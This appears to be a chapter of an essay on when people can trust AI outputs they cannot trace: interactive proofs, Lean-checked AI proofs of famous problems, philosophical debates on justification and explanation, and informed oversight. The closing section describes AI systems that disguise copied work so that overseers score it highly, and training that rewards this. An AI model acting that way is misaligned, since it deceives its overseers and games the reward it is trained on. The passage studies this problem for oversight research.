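For some of these problems the checker can also make random choices, though it then has a small chance of accepting a false claim. Schools used to teach a test of multiplication called casting out nines, in which you add up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. Suppose somebody claims that 12 × 13 = 165. The factors reduce to 3 and 4, and their product, 12, reduces to 3. The claimed answer also reduces to 3, so it passes, although the correct answer is 156. The test misses every error that is a multiple of 9, so a person who knows the test can always choose an error that passes.

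She can't do so if the checker picks the divisor after seeing her answer. If it picks 7, 12 × 13 leaves a remainder of 2 but 165 leaves 4, which exposes the error. The difference between a wrong answer and the right one has a limited number of prime factors, so a prime chosen at random from a large enough range will very probably expose the error.

Interactive proofs extend this idea to a conversation. A *verifier*, a fast program that makes random choices, questions a *prover*, which it does not trust and which may have unlimited computing power. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) states the two guarantees as follows, where s is the permitted probability of error.

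Completeness: some honest prover can always get the verifier to accept the correct output.

Soundness: for every input, every incorrect output and every prover, the probability that the verifier accepts is at most s.

Suppose the archivist has two printed sheets that look identical to her, and the model claims that their typefaces differ. She tosses a coin where the model can't observe it, uses the result to choose which sheet to photograph, and asks the model which one it is. If the model can't tell the sheets apart, it will be right half the time, and the probability that it is right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. She can therefore confirm that the sheets differ, even though she can't see the difference and the model never describes it. But the test doesn't confirm that the typefaces differ, because the model could also pass every round by detecting a faint stain in the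 corner of one sheet.

Interactive proofs are thought to cover many more problems than short certificates do. Amit and colleagues note that such proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These proofs can therefore establish that no shorter delivery route exists. However, the honest prover may need so much computation that no actual model could carry out the proof. A verifier can check still more by questioning two provers separately, as a detective questions two suspects. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes the result that such a verifier can check a computation exponentially longer than any it could run itself.

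### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues applied this theory to neural networks. In their example, a student asks a language model an algebra question, knowing that it scores 90 per cent on algebra tests. The score is only track-record evidence, so the student can't be sure that this particular answer is correct. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then proves it to a fixed verifier written by people. The verifier accepts an incorrect answer with probability at most s, so if it accepts a fraction β of the model's answers, at least a fraction β − s of all the model's answers are correct.

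They tested the idea on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using the same kind of witness as the 4 and −5 above. This verifier sends no queries and never accepts a wrong answer, so s is zero. They trained small networks in several ways and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| How they trained the network | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
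| On answers alone | 99.8% | not applicable |
| On answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| On answers with proofs, then with rewards for proofs that the verifier accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| On answers with proofs and some of the steps of Euclid's algorithm | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove answers lowered the networks' accuracy by about one percentage point. The verifier rejected 4 per cent of the best network's answers, and roughly two thirds of those were correct. For the network in the second row, nearly all of the rejected answers were correct. An overseer who treated rejection as proof of error would therefore discard many correct answers.

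Nobody has to know how these networks find their witnesses to trust an accepted answer. The training data for the best ones included only the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, yet they also proved answers for pairs that need more steps, so they had learned something beyond copying those steps.

The approach is narrow so far, because each task needs its own trained network and verifier. Amit and colleagues regard models that write proofs in Lean as further examples of self-proving models. Lean can express a very wide range of claims, but they must be stated formally. For reasoning in ordinary language, some researchers train the verifier too. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies when a learned verifier can reject every faulty chain of reasoning, including chains unlike those in its training data. The guarantee covers most problems drawn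 from the same source as the training problems. An overseer with an unusual problem would again be relying on its similarity to past cases, this time to trust the verifier.

People are also imperfect verifiers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the theory assumes a verifier that carries out each check exactly, but a tired archivist might mix up her photographs.

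A certificate can also cover how an answer was produced instead of whether it is correct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions "proofs of inference", which certify that a given model produced a given output, and "proofs of learning", which certify that its developers trained it on certain data. With a proof of inference, the archivist could be sure that the novelist's name came from the model she paid for and not a cheaper substitute, but she would know no more than before about who wrote the letter.

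### When the way an answer was found stops mattering

A sound checker can shift the archivist's odds a great deal, by the same formula she used for the model's track record. In the test with the two sheets, a model that can tell them apart always passes, and one that can't passes less than once in a million attempts. If she began with odds of 1 to 20 that the model could tell the sheets apart, a pass raises those odds to more than 50,000 to 1.

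Unlike the model's record on the trial letters, soundness doesn't depend on the new case resembling old ones. It limits false acceptances from every possible source, including one designed to deceive her, whereas judicial opinions come with no comparable limit.

An overseer can therefore ignore how an answer was found if a sound checker has accepted it and the checker tested the statement she cares about. If the checker can't err, as with the greatest common divisor, she doesn't need to know anything about how the answer was found. If the checker has a small probability of error, that probability applies to each attempt, so she needs to know how many attempts the source has made.

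## Proofs found by intuition and proofs found by machines

Mathematicians have often found a result by a method that was not a proof and then proved it another way. Archimedes described doing this in *The Method*, a letter he wrote to Eratosthenes in the third century BC. He found areas and volumes by imagining shapes balanced on a lever.

### Archimedes, Poincaré and Ramanujan

To find the volume of a sphere of radius r, Archimedes compared it with a cone and a cylinder, both with height and base radius 2r. All three share an axis, and the sphere touches the tip of the cone. In modern notation, a plane at distance x from that tip cuts the sphere in a circle of area π(2rx − x²), the cone in a circle of area πx² and the cylinder in a circle of area 4πr².

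The first two areas add up to 2πrx. If both circles hang on one arm of a lever, at distance 2r from the pivot, they balance the cylinder's circle at distance x on the other arm, because

2πrx × 2r = 4πr² × x.

This works for every x, so the whole sphere and cone at distance 2r should balance the whole cylinder, whose centre lies at distance r. Their combined volume must be half the cylinder's, or 4πr³. The cone's volume is 8πr³/3, which leaves 4πr³/3 for the sphere.

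The answer is right, but Archimedes told Eratosthenes that such arguments were not demonstrations. Modern readers usually say the gap is that he treats a solid as a stack of slices with no thickness. In *On the Sphere and Cylinder*, he proves the result without the lever, by deriving one contradiction from supposing that the sphere's volume is larger than this answer and another from supposing that it is smaller. He still thought the lever was worth using, because a proof is easier to find when one already has some idea of the answer.

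For centuries, scholars knew Archimedes' proofs and accepted his results without the letter, which J. L. Heiberg recovered in 1906 from a manuscript that a medieval scribe had scraped and reused for prayers. But in the seventeenth century John Wallis complained that Archimedes seemed to have deliberately hidden how he found his results, so that readers had to agree with him but couldn't learn to find such results themselves.

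Henri Poincaré described a more sudden discovery in *Science and Method* (1908). He had set aside his work on what he called Fuchsian functions to go on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, went on with his conversation, and checked the idea when he got home. He added that he had often felt just as certain of ideas that turned out to be wrong when he tried to prove them. He suspected that the unconscious mind passes on whatever appeals to a mathematician's sense of elegance, and some of his false ideas would have been elegant if they had been true.

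Srinivasa Ramanujan is the best case for trusting intuition. In 1913, when he was a clerk in Madras with little formal training, he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas almost without proofs. Hardy recognized some, proved others with effort and was defeated by a few. He later wrote that these had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. One series that Ramanujan published the next year gives π, and its first term alone yields

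π ≈ 9801 / (2206√2) = 3.14159273,

which is off by less than one ten-millionth. In 1985 Bill Gosper used the series to calculate about 17 million digits of π, two years before Jonathan and Peter Borwein published a proof of it.

Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were less reliable. He told Hardy that he had a function that gave the number of primes below any x, with an error that stayed small however large x became. It was in effect a function that Bernhard Riemann had used in 1859, and its errors do look small at first. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion, and the function is off by 79. But below ten billion it is off by 1,828, and as x grows, the error eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The errors depend on the complex zeros of the zeta function, and Hardy thought Ramanujan's theory was roughly what would be true if there were no such zeros.

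Ramanujan had a superb record overall and a poor one on this subject, and he stated both kinds of claim with confidence. Hardy's response seems right. He thought the record justified a great deal of attention and arranged for Ramanujan to come to Cambridge, but he also asked for proofs. He wrote that for the results that looked new and important, almost everything depended on whether the proofs were rigorous. Proofs matter partly because mathematicians build on one another's results. If 20 unproved claims each have a 95 per cent chance of being true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all are true is about 36 per cent.

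### The Navier–Stokes announcement

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI said that such a flow can break down, and published a paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and a Lean proof.

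About 10,000 agents, copies of a model that work in parallel and message each other, found the 166-page proof in 88 hours. Another model then turned it into 616,000 lines of Lean code. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), written soon afterwards, reports that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper.

People who ask whether such a proof has been checked may want to know whether the theorem is true, whether anyone understands why, whether the published argument is the one the computer checked, or where the ideas came from. The Lean proof is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it provides much less information about the other three questions.

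The theorem is very probably true. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that the code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct. Their agreement has almost nothing to do with the model's record. Some early reporters had only a press call to rely on. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) contrasted that call with the Lean proofs of related results that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had already posted for anyone to check.

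The theorem is narrower than the headlines suggested. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that OpenAI's construction drives the fluid with a smooth outside force. The official prize problem includes versions with such a force, but most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without one.

### A correct proof that teaches little

James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. He thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

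Poincaré made a similar complaint before computers existed. Gamburd quotes his remark that to understand a theory, one must know the reasons for taking the route to it, as well as knowing that the route "is not blocked by any obstacles". A certificate shows only that the route is open. Buckmaster hoped that work on the problem would yield new tools for studying turbulence and the lift on aircraft. For that, engineers and mathematicians would need to know what makes the flow break down, so they could tell whether the same breakdown happens under other conditions.

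Mathematicians accepted help from computers long before 2026. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations that no person could have worked through by hand. But people had devised the strategy and could explain it. Gamburd thinks the important change comes when nobody can explain the strategy. He contrasts this with work from the same month by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who also used AI heavily, but Buckmaster explained their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

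By this standard, nobody yet understood OpenAI's proof, though somebody still might. Gamburd predicts that models will produce proofs nobody could follow in a lifetime, because developers reward models when a proof checker accepts their work, whether or not a person can follow it. Developers could change the reward, so his prediction may not come true.

### Two proofs of one theorem

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found that the arguments differ. They begin with a school-level example in which a student tries to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the student wrongly factorizes the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they gave ChatGPT this faulty argument and asked for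 a Lean version, it found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A student who learned only that Lean had accepted the translation would think her own argument was sound.

This can happen whenever a model revises its translation until Lean accepts it, because Lean has no access to the argument the model started from. If that argument contains an error, the model can get a translation accepted only by departing from the argument.

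In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. The paper also bounds a term involving pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound, with an extra quantity, by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. The final theorem may need only a weaker lemma, and people who formalize proofs have good reasons to choose the version that is easier to prove. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is as secure as before, but only one of the proofs has been checked in Lean. A mathematician who wants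 to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in other work can't cite the Lean proof for it, and will have to check the lemma herself or use the weaker version with m + 5.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder in general than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in every case. That result concerns a method that would work on all mathematical texts. People can still compare a single lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did, though the team found the work slow and delicate.

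### Where the ideas came from

Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems before OpenAI began. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster says they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. By his account, the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He told NPR that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more about their work than it admitted.

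OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the company says its own investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. OpenAI does say that it started the project on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* adds that the company recognized the pair's priority on a related problem, the Euler equations with an outside force.

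The similarity between the two approaches is weak evidence of a leak, because both groups could have drawn on the same published work. Gamburd traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who spent several years building such solutions by hand for simpler equations. The rumours may also have helped, since a team that believes a problem can be solved has more reason to keep trying. To settle Buckmaster's allegation, an independent investigator would need records of what the model was trained on and what its agents could read. Checking the proof cannot show whether there was a leak, and a leak would not affect whether the theorem is true.

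### The Yang–Mills proof

Readers could at least compare the paper with the code for the Navier–Stokes proof, but OpenAI withheld both when it announced another result on 26 October. It said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists already trust the theory's predictions, but mathematicians had wanted a proof that it is well defined. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they checked it.

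The committee said it was satisfied on 10 November and released about a million lines of Lean code, but not the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee's members as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They released the remaining material on 25 November and marked it as unassessed. In a statement that day, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that the hard part was finding out whether the theorem in the Lean code was the one OpenAI had announced. The first formal theorem OpenAI offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

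Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, still thinks OpenAI overstated the result. The official description of the prize problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof, which shows that a series of approximations has a limit but doesn't establish enough about the limit's properties. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI proved existence only in this sense. His objection is compatible with the committee's finding, because the committee's tests could identify the theory without establishing everything the prize requires. He also says that by keeping the written proof secret for a month, the committee let misleading claims stand unchallenged. The committee defended the secrecy on the grounds that readers should receive such material with an account of what it does and does not establish. The weak first theorem partly supports that defence, but outside critics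 could have looked for the same flaw if the committee had given them the proof.

The origin of the ideas is clearer here than in the Navier–Stokes case. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the committee found that it lacks proper credit for the earlier work it rests on. Readers who knew the field could discover this from the proof itself, because that work was public.

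### A proof without a paper

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to the hypothesis, the complex zeros of the zeta function, which were missing from Ramanujan's theory of primes, all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. He published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no conventional paper.

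A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its public library of mathematics, said that they had full confidence in the proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026), they explain that Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully, and that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. So nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude about what the code proved. The Yang–Mills committee had no such statement to compare with OpenAI's theorem, and had to work out its own tests.

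Without a paper, there is no written argument that could disagree with the code, but mathematicians have very little to learn from. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he told readers the Lean code was "full of garbage" and that the argument could perhaps be much simpler.

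According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft that explains the methods. The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

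## The argument that an independent justification is enough

Most decisions that people hand to AI systems come with no proof that a checker could accept. Some philosophers hold that an overseer still doesn't need to know how the system reached its decision, as long as somebody can give good reasons for the result. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make this case in *Justifiability and AI*. Their main example is a system that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. Tom, a patient low in the queue, demands to know why he is there. They think Tom needs reasons that show whether his place is fair, and that a description of the model's workings wouldn't give him any.

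They rely on a distinction between two kinds of reason. A *motivating reason* is what actually moved an agent to act, while a *normative reason* is what counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he thinks he may have a blood-borne disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His wish for a test explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other people at risk.

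Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a decision should give the motivating reasons for it.
2. Programs that explain opaque models after the fact promise motivating reasons, but deliver normative reasons at most.
3. To justify a decision, people need only normative reasons, and they can find these without knowing what moved the model.
4. What matters to the people affected by a decision is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation.
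5. Therefore people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

### What a post hoc explainer provides

Post hoc explainers are programs that explain a model's output after the fact. One of the best known is LIME. Suppose a bank's model rejects Steve's loan application. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs the bank's model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, so LIME can report how much Steve's debts counted against him and how much his income helped.

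Another explainer, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs as friends might divide a taxi fare. Suppose Alice and Bob share a 20-dollar ride. If Alice books first, she accounts for 10 dollars of the fare and Bob adds 10. If Bob books first, he accounts for 15 and Alice adds 5. Averaging the two orders gives Alice a share of 7.50 dollars and Bob 12.50.

Babic and colleagues call such explanations rationalizations. The numbers LIME finds for Steve wouldn't fit another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. This doesn't show that the numbers are wrong about Steve. Suppose the bank's model multiplies income in thousands by years in the job, and approves any score of at least 100. Steve earns 30,000 and has worked for 2 years, so he scores 60. Another thousand in income would add 2 points, and another year would add 30. Stacey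 earns 15,000 and has worked for 6 years, so she scores 90. Another thousand would add 6 points to her score, and another year would add 15. The explanations for Steve and Stacey differ, but both are accurate.

A post hoc explainer can therefore give some true information about what affects an output. But suppose LIME correctly shows that the model refused Steve because of his postcode. He would know what counted against him, yet the bank would still have given him no good reason for the refusal. This supports the central claim that even an accurate explanation is not yet a justification.

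### How much depends on reliability

The abstract of *Justifiability and AI* concludes that a model can be trusted "as long as a model is justifiable". The body of the paper sets a stricter condition, that the model be "reliable and justifiable". By a justifiable model, Babic and colleagues mean one with an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. Suppose a hospital adopts the rule that kidneys go to the patients who would benefit most, but its model estimates those benefits no better than chance. The rule may be fair, but the rankings are worthless. Moral argument can show that expected benefit should count, but showing that a particular patient's expected benefit is low takes evidence that the model is accurate.

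Babic and colleagues' own example of paracetamol supports the same conclusion. Doctors have trusted the drug for decades, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. They attribute this trust to clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Trials provide track-record evidence, so the example is a good argument for trusting an unexplained process that has passed its tests, but not for trusting one on moral grounds alone.

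Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes a related argument by Alex John London, who wrote in 2019 that where doctors don't know the underlying causes of disease, putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients because some illnesses will go undiagnosed. If an opaque system finds 90 cancers out of 100 and an explainable one finds 80, choosing the explainable one leaves ten more cancers undiagnosed. This argument is hard to answer when those are the only two systems available. But Buijsman notes that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so a hospital may not face that choice.

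Babic and colleagues use another example to show that understanding isn't enough for trust. A simple, transparent program allocates organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the program would trust it less. They are right, but the example also shows the value of a process explanation, because a reviewer who couldn't read the program would have to find the fault in its results. Suppose 100 patients drive red sports cars, and each should have an even chance of an organ. The fault would lower the expected number of transplants among them from 50 to 45, and a fair program would produce 45 or fewer about 18 per cent of the time by chance. The reviewer would also have to think to ask about cars. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that outcome statistics are enough to identify bias. Such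 statistics work well for large groups that people already worry about, but much less well for small or unexpected ones.

### Computational reliabilism

If the argument depends so heavily on reliability, an overseer needs to know what reliability consists of. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) addresses this question for computer simulations, which can take more steps than anyone could check. If a person had to survey every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results. Durán and Formanek argue that a result is justified when it comes from a reliable process, a view they call computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this view to machine learning. Durán holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time.

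Track record matters a great deal on this view, but Durán writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He uses "reliability" to mean a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. LEDA's planarity test, for example, had a good record and still contained a bug. Durán therefore also asks whether developers validated the system properly, whether it draws on expert knowledge and accepted science, and whether the relevant scientific community has tested and debated its outputs.

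Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. Given one face from each group, the network would score the criminal's higher about 95 per cent of the time. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that nobody could justifiably call a man a criminal because of this network's output, since the network uses nothing that researchers know about crime, and what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances.

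A defender of plain track records could reply that the test results don't apply to strangers in the street, because they differ from the people in the photographs. But deciding which differences matter takes the kind of background knowledge Durán asks for.

Durán's view therefore depends on process more than it first appears to, because whether developers built accepted causal knowledge into a system is a fact about how it works. He doesn't ask an overseer to trace how the system reached a particular output, but she does have to know a fair amount about how people built and tested it. He also doesn't say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so the overseer may have to rely on her own judgment about a system with excellent test results and a weak scientific basis.

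### Whether a good record covers the case at hand

Even if a hospital can justify using its model, Tom may want a justification for his own place in the queue. Babic and colleagues think he may have a right to one. They would not expect a justification for each prediction in high-speed financial trading, but they think one is particularly important when a decision allocates scarce medical care. For decisions in between, they suggest that people could apply for a justification, much as they would for an appeal.

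Buijsman connects the case for accuracy with John Rawls's account of criminal trials. On that account, a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a court that follows it consistently is justified even when its verdict is wrong. This could show that the hospital did nothing wrong in following its model, but Tom's ranking might still be a mistake.

Suppose the model is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, but only 20 of the 50 among them who have a rare kidney disease. If Tom has the disease, the relevant accuracy is 40 per cent, not 95. His doctor can allow for this if she knows his diagnosis and has seen the breakdown, but not if nobody has identified the weakness.

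Durán describes a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, probably because hospitals had given asthmatic patients extra care. A hospital that used the rating to send them home would take away the care that had made it accurate. More tests on old records wouldn't reveal the danger, because the model would pass them. But a doctor who learned that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk would see at once that something was wrong.

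Models can also fail without warning on unfamiliar data. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe a model that used a single galaxy to infer the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10 per cent. The model learned from galaxies in one set of simulations and failed on galaxies from another, and a model trained on the second set failed on the first. Because the networks were opaque, nobody could easily find out what they had learned.

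Doboszewski and Elder nonetheless think astronomers can trust opaque methods under certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must keep track of possible biases and test the method in areas they have already explored by other means. In new territory, its results must also agree with those of independent methods.

The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose two methods each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and both say yes, the probability that they are right is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 per cent. If the second method makes the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 90 per cent. Doboszewski and Elder have this worry about PRIMO, a program that produced a sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87.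 PRIMO relies on simulations and on earlier estimates from the same observations, so its agreement with the earlier results is weaker evidence than it looks. The archivist would have a similar problem if she asked a second language model about her letter, because both models may have learned from the same edited volumes.

### Outputs that only guide attention

An overseer can avoid many of these difficulties by treating an opaque output as a suggestion. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opacity does not harm a scientific claim if the network only guides attention and scientists justify the claim separately. He places the output in the context of discovery and the claim in the context of justification.

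One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between certain geometric properties of a knot and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. They then measured how much each input affected the predictions, and three stood out. They formed a conjecture from these three, looked for and found knots that violated it, and revised it into a theorem, which they proved without referring to the network.

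Measuring the influence of the inputs was a kind of post hoc explanation. Duede replies that the mathematicians could have found the same three inputs by trying combinations, and that the proof doesn't depend on how they found them. He seems right about both. Such methods are easier to defend as a source of leads than as a source of reasons to give to Steve, because a bad lead wastes only some of a mathematician's time.

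In Duede's other example, scientists trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the network scored the first higher about 85 per cent of the time. The best existing theory did so about 58 per cent of the time. The scientists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Geophysicists hadn't considered these quantities relevant before. The revised theory then had to be justified independently of the network, by fitting established physics and predicting aftershocks better than the old theory did. This separate justification is weaker than a proof, because a theory can fit past earthquakes and fail on future ones.

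Duede doesn't extend his argument to outputs that scientists treat as findings. He thinks that past accuracy usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require, and that for now only a transparent network could supply the missing justification. Durán disagrees, since computational reliabilism is meant to justify outputs without transparency. The models that failed on unfamiliar galaxies support Duede's caution. But transparency would help only if the network's workings contained reasons that experts could recognize and assess.

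His solution also works only if someone has the time and ability to build the separate justification. The archivist has time to look for one, but a doctor who has to treat a patient within the hour may have little besides the model's output and its record.

### The case for requiring explanations

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results should often want explanations. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so an accurate model improves outcomes only if that person follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. People are bad at this. In one experiment he cites, participants trying to identify deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

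Other people rely on the system too much. In an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, those using a system that was 85 per cent accurate chose worse than those using one that was 75 per cent accurate. The recruiters with the more accurate system spent less time on each candidate.

Explanations wouldn't necessarily help. Buijsman reports that people's decisions have improved little or not at all when researchers have shown them which inputs mattered most, or which changes would have altered the output. He suspects these explanations failed because they didn't give people real understanding of the system. The participants were no better at predicting what it would do next.

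Explanations did reduce overreliance in a few studies where researchers designed them to make the answer easier to check. Buijsman counts this in favour of explainability, but it fits the opposing view at least as well. If an explanation helps because it lets the user check the answer, it serves as an independent justification, whether or not it accurately describes how the network reached that answer.

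His argument is stronger when it concerns changing a decision or a system. Suppose the hospital tells Tom that he ranks low because other patients would gain more years of life, and Tom proves that this is false. If expected years of life never affected the model's ranking, the model may go on ranking him and similar patients low for whatever reason it did before. The hospital could have a doctor decide his case afresh, which would help Tom but leave the fault in the system. To correct the system, its developers need to know something about what causes its errors. Sometimes they can work this out from its outputs, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but Buijsman expects many errors to be subtler.

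He recommends keeping the outputs of opaque systems at a distance from the final decision, much as Duede does in science, rather than giving up the systems. One system for diagnosing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possibilities to consider and tests to run, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who can then justify it entirely by the test results. In a breast cancer screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system independently examined the images, and a woman went for further tests if either flagged her.

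This arrangement protects the reasons for the final decision, but it leaves the earlier choices unexplained. If the sepsis system fails to suggest a test, the doctor can't learn anything from that test unless she thinks of it herself. Buijsman also describes a health insurer whose system pays some claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can ask the employee for reasons, but the employee can't say why the system didn't pay that claim at once.

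## Outputs whose worth depends on how they were made

A doctor can check the sepsis system's suggestion with a test. But suppose the archivist asks the language model for an original essay on the novelist, to print in an exhibition catalogue. She can judge the writing and check the facts, though she can't tell from the page whether the model copied the essay from a book she has never read.

In 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, called this difficulty the informed oversight problem. A model, A, produces an output, and an overseer, B, scores it. Developers then train A by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works as intended only if B's scores match what the outputs are worth, and they may not if A's output depends on facts B missed.

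Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, follow Christiano in arguing that trouble can arise even when A is no cleverer than B, because some bad acts are easier to carry out than to detect. They imagine a system that writes novels and is much less intelligent than a person. It copies an existing novel and changes the wording by a simple rule, so that a text search finds nothing. A person who compared the two books would see the copying at once, but she would first have to know which book had been copied.

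Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an online encyclopedia entry, states more exactly that B's score for an output y must be an "efficient" estimate of its true worth, U(y), relative to A, which means that A could not predict in which direction the score will be wrong. B can make many mistakes and still meet this condition. But if copied essays reliably score 9 out of 10 and are worth nothing, training will favour copying, even if A has no plan to deceive B.

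### How well people detect copying

In an earlier study, experts rated research proposals by language models as more novel than proposals by people, but they assumed that nobody had plagiarized. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to look for sources. The experts found that a significant portion were skilfully disguised copies of existing work, up to 24 per cent according to *AgentRxiv* (2025). The true share could be lower, because people told to look for copying may count some ordinary resemblances as copying, or higher, because they can also miss sources.

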